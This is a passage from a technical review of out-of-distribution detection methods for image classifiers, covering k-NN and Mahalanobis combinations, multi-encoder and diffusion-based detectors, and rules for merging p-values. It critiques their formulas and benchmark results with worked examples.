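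The two distances enter the score as follows, where *kd* is the k-NN distance, *md* the Mahalanobis distance and *n* the number of features:

- *kc* = −√*n* · log(*kd*)
- *mc* = log[ exp(−*md*²/2) / √det(2π*M*′) ]
- score = *kc* + *mc*

A higher score means a more familiar input. The determinant is the same for every input, so the novelty ranking depends only on √*n* · log(*kd*) + *md*²/2.

Rajasekaran and colleagues say they avoid weighted addition because it would force the user to choose weights, but the √*n* that multiplies their k-NN term is itself a weight. It equals 22.6 if *n* is the number of features in the penultimate layer, 512. The Mahalanobis term is the logarithm of a Gaussian density, and the logarithm of the k-NN density estimate described earlier would contain log(*kd*) multiplied by 511. Multiplying by √*n* instead gives the k-NN term less than a twentieth of the influence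 it would have in a plain sum of log densities.

The Mahalanobis term can also dominate the formula for extreme inputs. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so raising *kd* from 0.5 to its maximum of 2 adds only 22.6 × log 4 = 31 to the novelty. Raising *md* from 8 to 16 adds 96, and *md* has no upper limit.

The table shows the AUROC of the two distances and their combination on ResNet-18 networks.

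| OOD data | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | k-NN, CIFAR-10 | COMBOOD, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 | k-NN, CIFAR-100 | COMBOOD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD average | 84.77% | 90.64% | 91.13% | 70.82% | 80.18% | 78.76% |
| MNIST | 79.81% | 94.26% | 91.28% | 60.36% | 82.36% | 77.74% |
| SVHN | 99.67% | 92.67% | 99.06% | 98.78% | 84.15% | 97.69% |
| Textures | 96.41% | 93.16% | 95.98% | 89.59% | 83.66% | 90.19% |
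| Places365 | 86.13% | 91.77% | 92.27% | 69.16% | 79.43% | 77.85% |
| Far-OOD average | 90.50% | 92.96% | 94.64% | 79.47% | 82.40% | 85.86% |

The combination has the best far-OOD average for both networks, but on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets it does worse than k-NN alone. The far-OOD gains over k-NN come almost entirely from SVHN. Without SVHN, the averages would be 93.2% for the combination and 93.1% for k-NN on CIFAR-10, and 81.9% and 81.8% on CIFAR-100.

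The combination beat both of its parts on four of the 12 test sets, counting the near-OOD sets individually, and fell between them on the other eight. Its main benefit is therefore protection against relying on the wrong distance, since users rarely know what kind of novelty to expect. However, its AUROC was lower than k-NN's on sets such as MNIST. On ImageNet the gains over k-NN were small, from 80.81% to 81.38% on near-OOD data and from 98.01% to 98.44% on far-OOD data.

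Rajasekaran and colleagues also tested the method on images of documents. On two test sets, the AUROC rose from 97.35% to 98.52% and from 97.78% to 98.72%. Among 500 test images, errors fell from 79 with k-NN to 39 with the combination. This reduction is useful in practice, though its size depends on the thresholds.

They report that most of the gains over k-NN on the standard benchmarks are statistically significant. Their test compares the two detectors' decisions on the same images, so it doesn't show that the gains would hold after retraining the network. This limitation matters most for SVHN, where Szyc and colleagues found that k-NN's AUROC depends heavily on the random seed.

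### Several ways of extracting features

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, come closer to separating the effect of the formula from that of the features. They combine three scores (the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor) with five ways of turning a network's activations into a feature vector:

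- Global average pooling, the usual method, averages each feature over all image positions.
- Global maximum pooling takes the largest value instead.
- Cross-dimensional weighting gives some positions and features more weight before adding up.
- Selective aggregation keeps only the largest connected region with above-average activation.
- Layer concatenation joins the averages from several layers into one long vector.

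The first four usually summarise the same layer, so they can recover details that averaging hides but not details that earlier layers have discarded. Layer concatenation can also recover some of the discarded details.

The table shows how the AUROC changes when layer concatenation replaces ordinary averaging and the formula stays the same. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network and OOD data | Mahalanobis, average | Mahalanobis, several layers | Local outlier factor, average | Local outlier factor, several layers |
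|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 97.8% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.3% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| MobileNetV2, SVHN | 85.4% | 86.2% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 86.9% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.8% |

Whether the extra layers helped depended on the detection method. They improved the local outlier factor in all six cases, by nearly 17 points in one of them, but improved the Mahalanobis distance in three and hurt it in three. A likely reason is that longer vectors make it harder to estimate the covariance matrix, which the local outlier factor doesn't use.

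Walkowiak and colleagues pair each of three scores with each of five extraction methods, which gives 15 detectors. Because the detectors' scores have incompatible ranges, the team rescales each score to between 0 and 1 according to where it falls among the scores of held-out ID images. A neural network with 100 hidden units then merges the 15 scores.

The merged detector did best on most of the benchmarks. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, it beat the second-best detector by about 4 points. A version that merged the three scores using only ordinary averaged features was often second best, but the full version consistently beat it. This suggests that merging scores and adding features both help.

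However, the merging network was trained on a random 20% of the test data, which included OOD images from the same dataset as those it was tested on. It could therefore learn which of the 15 scores detect house numbers before it was tested on them. A detector for unknown animals has no such examples to learn from, so its gains would probably be smaller.

### Several encoders

*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) uses three encoders trained on large datasets: CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN. ViT-MSN learned to match partly hidden versions of an image.

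Forte calculates four statistics for each input in a test batch instead of using a distance directly. Let *R* be the distance from the input to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same batch.

- Precision is 1 if at least one reference vector is closer to the input than to its own *k*-th nearest reference vector, and 0 otherwise.
- Recall is the share of reference vectors within *R* of the input.
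- Density, as the paper defines it, is the recall divided by *k*.
- Coverage is 1 if the nearest reference vector is closer than *R*, and 0 otherwise.

Defined this way, the four statistics are partly redundant. Density is proportional to recall, and coverage is 1 whenever recall is above 0 (apart from exact ties). But the paper also says that density should be close to 1 for ID inputs, which doesn't fit its formula. It fits an older definition, which counts the reference vectors that have the input within their own *k*-th neighbour distance and divides by *k*. If the experiments used that definition, density does add information.

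Recall and coverage also depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Suppose *k* = 1 and the six reference vectors on the circle are horses at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and giraffes at 90, 100 and 110. If a batch contains an elephant at 55 degrees and a horse at 15 degrees, the elephant's nearest neighbour in the batch is 40 degrees away. Two reference vectors are closer than that, so the elephant's recall is 2/6 and its coverage is 1. If the batch also contains a second elephant at 57 degrees, the first elephant's nearest neighbour is 2 degrees away, and its recall and coverage drop to 0. Precision is 0 in both cases, but recall and coverage could make a new kind of animal look more familiar when it is rare in the batch than when it is common.

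Ganguly and colleagues divide the ID data into a reference set, a batch of familiar inputs, and a test set. They fit a density model or a one-class boundary to the statistics of the familiar batch, then flag inputs whose statistics are unusual. This method needs neither class labels nor OOD examples.

Ganguly and colleagues report better results than earlier unsupervised methods and say that combining the encoders makes detection more robust. But their unsupervised baselines use Glow, which estimates image density from pixels, and their supervised baselines are the best published results on any architecture. These comparisons measure the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of the statistics from that of stronger encoders. A strong encoder isn't enough by itself, since Ganguly and colleagues note that DINOv2 performed poorly on OpenOOD with a simple linear classifier and the maximum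 logit.

### Several measures of a reconstruction

Jaziri and colleagues want a detector that can also tell different kinds of shift apart. A classifier's owner may want to denoise a corrupted image but collect more examples of a new animal, and a single novelty score can't show which to do.

Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds different amounts of noise to a new image, lets the model remove the noise, and compares the noisy and denoised versions. Four measures describe the result at each noise level:

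- Mean squared error compares the pixels.
- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure.
- LPIPS compares the features of a separate image network.
- Local complexity measures how stable the diffusion model's internal features are under small changes.

DISC adds statistics of texture and spatial frequency, because a learned measure such as LPIPS can miss changes that its network has learned to ignore. The measures at 10 or 20 noise levels form one long vector per image.

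Jaziri and colleagues support this design with a proof about single scores. If many different inputs share the same score, making some of them more common and others rarer can change the distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores. For example, if standing horses and horses lying down have the same distribution of scores, a batch of only standing horses has the same score distribution as a mixed batch. Any detector based only on that score flags both batches equally often, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

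The proof is a weaker argument for using several measures than it may seem. The new distributions contain only inputs that already occur in the ID data, so the proof doesn't cover an input such as an elephant. The same construction works for a vector of 100 measures, as long as different images can share a vector. Adding measures reduces the number of such images but rarely eliminates them.

With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, Jaziri and colleagues fitted an isolation forest to individual measures and to the full set. The table shows some of the AUROC results.

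| OOD data | Pixel error | SSIM | LPIPS | Texture | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a black patch | 48.2% | 84.9% | 68.5% | 89.8% | 76.7% |
| Butterflies | 98.3% | 82.6% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% | 49.8% | 83.7% | 95.6% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 61.1% | 58.8% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| Mirrored images | 50.5% | 50.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Average of eight sets | 65.0% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

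The measures complement each other. Pixel error detects the butterflies almost perfectly but not the black patches, which texture detects well despite doing poorly on the butterflies. As with COMBOOD, the combination usually performs between its best and worst measures, and on average it does only slightly better than texture alone. No measure detects the mirrored images, which is reasonable because ImageNet contains horses facing both ways.

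DISC's advantage is larger when the task is to identify the kind of shift. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled examples of five kinds, including added noise, covered images and new objects. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. They gave the same task to classifiers that used conventional novelty scores, including the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM.

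| Evidence used | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single conventional score | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| Ten conventional scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Pixel error from the diffusion model | 38.2% | 39.1% |
| All DISC measures | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining ten existing scores worked almost as well as DISC, so most of the improvement over a single score did not require a diffusion model. On ImageNet, the ten scores did badly even when combined. Pixel error from the diffusion model alone beat them, and the other measures added another 23 points. In a separate test, removing one group of measures at a time lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 points, so no single group is essential.

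These accuracies depend on labelled examples of every kind of shift, which a user would have for known camera faults but not for undiscovered animals. DISC also has to run the diffusion model many times for each image, which makes it much slower than computing a distance. The extra computation did not improve ordinary detection on CIFAR-10, where DISC had an AUROC of 82.6% and the Mahalanobis distance had 84.2%.

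### Better formulas or better features

Only some of these experiments can show whether an improvement comes from the formula or the features.

| Method | Features beyond the penultimate layer | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| DiMMAD | None (it uses light-curve features) | Unclear, as no test used a single metric |
| NNGuide | None | Formula |
| ViM | None | Formula, where it improves on the energy score |
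| Norm and Mahalanobis distance | Earlier blocks | Unclear, as the training loss also changed |
| COMBOOD | Extreme values from every layer | Unclear, as each distance used different features |
| Forte | Three other encoders | Unclear, as the other methods used different networks |
| Ensemble of 15 detectors | Earlier layers and other pooling methods | Both, with help from OOD examples |
| DISC, for identifying shifts | Diffusion model and image statistics | Mostly formula on CIFAR-10, both on ImageNet |

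COMBOOD is the hardest case to judge. Rajasekaran and colleagues say it works best when the two distances use different features, but their tables don't include a version in which both use the same ones. Its large gain on SVHN could come from the earlier layers, which also helped the local outlier factor on that dataset. But in Sun and colleagues' tests on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance beat k-NN on SVHN even though both used the penultimate layer, so the distance itself may explain part of the gain. Testing both distances on both sets of features would show how much each choice contributes.

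## Merging scores and controlling false alarms

Adding raw novelty scores gives the most weight to whichever score has the widest range. Suppose horses have k-NN distances between 0.1 and 0.35 and squared Mahalanobis distances between 450 and 575. A horse with distances of 0.2 and 520 has a sum of 520.2. An elephant with distances of 1.2 and 500 has a sum of 501.2, so it appears less novel than the horse, although its k-NN distance is more than three times that of any horse. Differences in range also affect DiMMAD's median and COMBOOD's sum.

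Two common remedies are min-max scaling, which maps the lowest and highest values to 0 and 1, and z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combine and Conquer* that neither corrects for the shape of a score's distribution. If the horses' scores follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.13% of horses have a z-score above 3, compared with 1.8% if the scores follow an exponential distribution. The same z-score can therefore be stronger evidence of novelty from one detector than from another.

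### From scores to p-values

A p-value puts every score on the same scale. It is the share of ID inputs that score at least as high as the new input, so a low p-value means that the input is unusual. With *n* held-out ID inputs, the usual estimate is

*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (1 + *n*).

The ten ID scores used earlier to illustrate AUROC were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. Only one of them is at least as high as a new score of 13, so its p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. A new score of 18 has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09.

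The added 1 counts the new input. If that input is another horse or giraffe from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so the probability that its p-value is α or lower is at most α. The added 1 also means that no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% threshold needs at least 19 held-out inputs and a 0.1% threshold at least 999.

The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out inputs and a 5% threshold, the false alarm rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 inputs, this falls to 0.7 points. The guarantee also applies to the ID data as a whole rather than to each class. If only 1% of the animals are giraffes, a detector could flag every giraffe and still keep its overall false alarm rate below 5%.

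### Rules for combining p-values

Suppose a detector computes five independent scores, each with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and flags an input when any score exceeds its threshold. An in-distribution input avoids all five false alarms with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the combined false alarm rate is 22.6%. Setting each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate lowers the combined rate to 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

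The Bonferroni rule generalises this to any number of scores *K*. It multiplies the smallest p-value by *K* and flags the input if the result is at most α. The scores don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Fisher's rule adds up the evidence from all the scores:

*F* = −2 Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

For ID inputs with independent scores, *F* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*K* degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the observed *F*. For two p-values with product *P*, the combined p-value is *P*(1 − ln *P*). For example, two p-values of 0.04 have a product of 0.0016 and a combined p-value of 0.012.

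If the two scores are copies of each other, however, the second adds no evidence and the true combined p-value is still 0.04. Brown's correction, which Dadalto and colleagues use, replaces the chi-squared distribution with a stretched one that matches the mean and variance of *F* on ID data. With two copies, *F* has a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, instead of the 8 that independent scores would give. The corrected distribution is twice a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of exactly 0.04.

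The Benjamini-Hochberg rule is a compromise between Bonferroni and Fisher. It sorts the *K* p-values and flags the input if the *i*-th smallest is at most α*i*/*K* for at least one *i*. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version divides these limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which makes the rule valid under any dependence between the p-values. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) applies both rules to p-values from different layers of a network. Doubling the mean of the p-values also gives a valid p-value under any dependence.

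The table shows the combined p-values for two inputs with five scores each.

| Rule | One of 0.001, four of 0.5 | Five of 0.04 | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 0.20 | Any |
| Fisher | 0.036 | 0.0004 | None |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.005 | 0.04 | None, or some positive kinds |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.011 | 0.091 | Any |
| Twice the mean | 0.80 | 0.08 | Any |

Averaging p-values can hide one clear alarm. For the input where one of the five scores has a p-value of 0.001, Bonferroni raises an alarm at a 1% threshold but Fisher's method does not, and doubling the mean p-value makes the input look ordinary. Fisher's method is far more sensitive when all the scores are slightly unusual, but if the five scores are copies of one another, its combined p-value is too small by a factor of about 100.

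### A guarantee on false alarms

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that adding scores can fail even when they have the same scale. In their example, two independent scores are each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs. A new kind of input shifts the means to 1 and −1. The shifts cancel in the sum, so a threshold on the sum with a 5% false alarm rate catches only 5% of the new inputs. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule catches about 17%. If both means shift to 1, the sum catches about 41% and Benjamini-Hochberg about 32%.

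Their own detector divides the Benjamini-Yekutieli limits by 1 + ε to allow for a held-out set that is unrepresentative by chance. If the set is large enough for the chosen ε, the false alarm rate for that particular set is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, however the scores depend on one another. The resulting limits are strict. With 11 scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, a single score can raise the alarm by itself only if its p-value is 0.0015 or less.

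Magesh and colleagues combined the energy score with Mahalanobis distances and Gram scores from four or five layers. A Gram score measures whether pairs of features are active together more or less strongly than in the training data. The table shows the share of OOD inputs detected at a 10% false alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as ID.

| Network and OOD data | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gram | Energy | All scores |
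|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 82.8% | 87.9% | 96.0% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-34, LSUN | 91.0% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 42.4% | 94.6% |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 84.1% | 96.4% | 81.8% | 96.9% | 97.8% |

The combination's main advantage is consistency. Across four OOD datasets, its detection rate on the DenseNet stayed between 94.6% and 97.8%, while the energy score's ranged from 42.4% to 96.9%. But on LSUN, most of the improvement over the usual Mahalanobis distance comes from measuring it at more layers, so the choice of features matters there as much as the rule for combining scores.

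The held-out set in these tests was 5,000 images from the training data. If the networks had also trained on those images, the p-values of new ID images would tend to be too low and the guarantee would not strictly apply. But the measured false alarm rates stayed within the bound in every setting. The theorem does not guarantee any level of detection, because detection depends on OOD inputs nobody has seen.

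### When a low p-value means "accept"

A p-value's meaning depends on the hypothesis being tested. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) reverses the usual hypothesis, so its classifier declines to answer unless the evidence favours a familiar class.

At each layer, p-DkNN finds the nearest validation examples and uses t-tests to check whether those of one class are closer to the input than those of another. It averages the p-values over the layers and doubles the result, then does the same over the pairs of classes. A low final value means one class is clearly closest, so the classifier may accept the input.

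An elephant can be far from every class and still be clearly closer to the horses than to the giraffes. The tests alone would accept it, so p-DkNN also rejects inputs that are too far from the convex hull of the predicted class. The hull is the smallest region without dents that contains the class's examples. In an experiment with three clusters of points in the plane, p-DkNN rejected every point in a distant new cluster, always because of the hull check. For a new cluster between the three known ones, 53% of rejections came from the p-values and 47% from the hull check.

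p-DkNN accepted fewer OOD images than the maximum softmax probability on five of eight pairs of ID and OOD image datasets. With thresholds that accepted about 91% of ID clothing images, p-DkNN accepted 16.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 74.8% for the softmax. But with traffic signs as ID, p-DkNN accepted more OOD images than the softmax, at 26.9% of CIFAR-10 images compared with 16.9%.

Dziedzic and colleagues use t-tests that limit how often their method declares one class closest when none is. This is different from limiting how often the classifier accepts OOD inputs, which is how they describe the method. The method can also reject familiar data. A strict version rejected 10% of ordinary MNIST digits, although the classifier was about 99% accurate on them.

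### How much the rule matters

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 existing detectors on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as ID. They converted each detector's score to a p-value using held-out ID data, then merged the p-values with Fisher's rule. The merged score had an average AUROC of 89.8% over eight OOD datasets, compared with 88.4% for the best single detector, 83.4% for k-NN and 69.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. Fisher's rule beat all 14 detectors on four of the eight datasets. On each of the other four, at least one detector did better alone, but a user would not know in advance which one.

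They also tried simpler ways of scaling and combining the same scores. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Scaling | Mean | Most suspicious score | Least suspicious score | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 89.1% | 87.9% | 85.6% | – |
| z-scores | 89.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% | – |
| p-values | 89.3% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 89.8% |

When scores were merged by taking their mean, p-values did no better than z-scores. P-values improved ranking by at most half a point; their advantage is that a threshold on them has a known meaning.

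Brown's correction rescales the combined score without changing the order of the inputs, so it doesn't affect these AUROC figures. It corrects the threshold but not the relative weight of each detector. Several of the 14 detectors, including the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the energy score, rely on the classifier's outputs. If they make the same mistake, Fisher's rule counts it several times.

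Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, compared four rules, using sets of up to four scores chosen from 28:

- Majority vote flags an input if at least half of the scores pass their thresholds.
- The empirical joint distribution gives the share of ID inputs that score no higher than the new input on every score at once, and the rule flags the input if this share is large.
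- Copulas estimate the same share from a fitted curve for each score and a function that describes how the scores depend on one another.
- Centre-outward quantiles rank ID inputs by how far they lie from the bulk of the ID scores, and the rule flags inputs outside a chosen quantile.

The table shows the AUROC when all four rules use the same search method to choose their scores.

| ID data and shift | Best single score | Majority vote | Joint distribution | Copulas | Centre-outward |
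|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

All four rules improved on the best single score by about 2 points on average, and their averages are within 0.4 points of one another. A majority vote did nearly as well as methods that are much harder to implement. Combining more than four scores brought no further benefit and sometimes lowered the AUROC.

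Rules with similar averages can catch different inputs. The joint-distribution rule uses the share of ID inputs that fall below the new input on every score. That share can't exceed the share below it on any one score, so the rule can miss an input that is extreme on only one. With two independent scores and a 5% false alarm rate, the rule flags an input only if the joint share is above 0.70. It would accept an elephant that scores higher than every horse on one measure but only at the median on the other, because the joint share would be 0.5.

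### Groups of inputs

Fisher's rule can combine several scores for one input, but not the unadjusted p-values of different inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that p-values computed from the same held-out set depend on one another, which makes Fisher's rule invalid, and proposes adjusted p-values that avoid the problem.

Testing a whole group can be useful when a shift affects many inputs at once, as with a faulty camera. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tests groups of about 100 images of bacteria. The test describes each image by several novelty measures, including k-NN distances, then checks whether images within each group are more alike than they would be if the images were randomly reassigned to groups. Dadalto and colleagues could perfectly distinguish shifted groups from unshifted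 ones with only eight images per group when every image in the shifted groups was OOD. However, a group test can't identify which image is novel, and a single novel image among 100 may not change the group enough to be detected.

### Choosing scores on known OOD data

The gains that Novello and colleagues report depend on choosing a good set of scores. They chose sets separately for near-OOD and far-OOD data, using half of the images in each OOD benchmark, and tested them on the other half. When they used copulas and a different search method, the best near-OOD and far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 shared only one score.

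Dadalto and colleagues tested every subset of their 14 detectors and reported the best set of four for an easy OOD dataset and for a hard one. The two sets have no detector in common. On the hard dataset, the best four reached an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 75.8% for all 14, but finding them required the test labels. Choosing scores or weights on known OOD data may therefore tune a detector to those particular shifts.

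This risk is greatest when a model learns the whole combination from examples. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 19 measures to reject unsuitable images in species recognition. The measures include k-NN distances, softmax probabilities, the feature norm, and the distance in the tree of species between the predictions of a linear classifier and a k-NN classifier. With the 8,142 species of iNaturalist 2018 as ID and ImageNet photographs without organisms as OOD, detection at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 54.3% to 83.3%.

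The improvement is large, and the 1% rate is more realistic than the 5% or 10% used in most tests. But the forest was trained on 80% of the images and tested on the other 20%, which came from the same ID and OOD datasets. The result shows that COOD can recognise new photographs of a kind it has already seen. That is useful for an app whose users often submit selfies or landscapes, but it is weaker evidence that COOD would detect an undiscovered species.

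Novello and colleagues also chose sets of detectors using substitute OOD data from separate datasets. Many of these sets still outperformed the individual detectors, so the selection can carry over to some extent. A stricter test would leave out one whole kind of shift at a time, choose the scores and weights using the others, and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Multiplying scores

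Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies scores instead of converting them to p-values. A higher result means a more familiar input:

MME = exp(SCALE − ViM) · fDBD · PCA · CO⁺ · NME⁺.

SCALE is an energy-type score computed after rescaling the features. ViM, fDBD and PCA use features with their extreme values clipped, and PCA measures how well the main directions of the training data reconstruct the clipped features. NME⁺ measures closeness to the nearest class mean. CO⁺ doubles the score if the nearest class mean and the highest logit indicate the same class. On a BiT network, a type of ResNet, the two classes matched for 74% of ImageNet images and for between 32% and 52% of the images in four OOD datasets.

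With ImageNet as ID and the BiT network, the ensemble had a mean FPR95 of 27.57%, which Rakotoarivony describes as a 6% improvement on the best existing method. It came first on three of the four OOD datasets. With a vision transformer, it had the best average but came first only on Textures. These results support the ensemble on the usual benchmarks, but the methods it combines are recent and had already done well on similar benchmarks, so choosing them may have involved some indirect tuning.

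Rakotoarivony also offers a mathematical argument. For a score *S*, let

V(*S*) = E_ID[*S*] − E_OOD[*S*],

the gap between the mean scores of ID and OOD inputs. The proposition is that V of a product is at least as large as the largest V of its factors, provided that each factor has at least as high a mean on ID data as on OOD data and that the factors' covariance is at least as high on ID data. Rakotoarivony concludes that the product separates ID from OOD data at least as well as the best individual score.

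The conclusion doesn't follow, because a larger gap between the means doesn't imply better separation. Multiplying a score by 10 makes the gap ten times as large but leaves every ranking unchanged. The simplified proof relies on being able to rescale scores this way.

Multiplying two scores can widen the gap between the class means and still make the ranking worse. Suppose a score gives every horse 3 and every elephant 2, so V is 1 and the AUROC is 100%. If we multiply the score by random noise that is 1 or 3 with equal probability, whatever the animal, the noise has a mean of 2 for both animals and no covariance with the score, so it meets both conditions. Horses now score 3 or 9 and elephants 2 or 6. The gap between the means has doubled to 2, but a horse scoring 3 ranks below an elephant scoring 6, and the AUROC has fallen to 75%. In general, multiplying a good score by independent positive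 noise with a mean of 1 or more satisfies the proposition while making detection worse.

Real scores are not pure noise, but a score that fails on a particular shift can behave much like noise there. The evidence for the Multi-Method Ensemble therefore comes from its experiments, not from the proposition.

### The shape of the accepted region

Every combined detector divides the possible sets of scores into an accepted region and a flagged one. At a 5% false alarm rate, the accepted region must contain 95% of ID inputs. At this fixed rate, changing the rule for combining scores changes the shape of the accepted region but not the share of ID inputs inside it.

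For two independent scores and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the any-alarm rule flags an input if either p-value is below 0.0253, Fisher's rule if the product of the p-values is below 0.0087, and the mean rule if their sum is below 0.316.

| The two p-values | Any alarm | Fisher | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.80 | Flagged | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | Accepted | Flagged | Flagged |
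| 0.15 and 0.15 | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

No rule in the table flags everything that the other two flag. If elephants usually have one very low p-value, the any-alarm rule is the best of the three. If both p-values are usually moderately low, Fisher or the mean is better. Choosing the best region would require knowing how the scores of OOD inputs are distributed, which is why Dadalto and colleagues call an optimal test unfeasible.

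Adding an uninformative score can make a detector miss outliers it would otherwise catch. Suppose a detector with one score and a 5% threshold flags an elephant whose p-value is 0.03. If we add four independent scores that are useless for elephants and raise an alarm when any score crosses its threshold, we have to lower each threshold to about 1.02% to keep the same false alarm rate. The detector then misses the elephant unless one of the useless scores happens to raise an alarm.

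A shifted input still escapes detection if its scores fall inside the accepted region. An elephant with p-values of 0.40 and 0.60 looks like an ordinary horse on both scores, so a rule that flagged it would also flag many horses. A different rule could reject that part of the region, but it would have to accept inputs that the current rule rejects or raise more false alarms.
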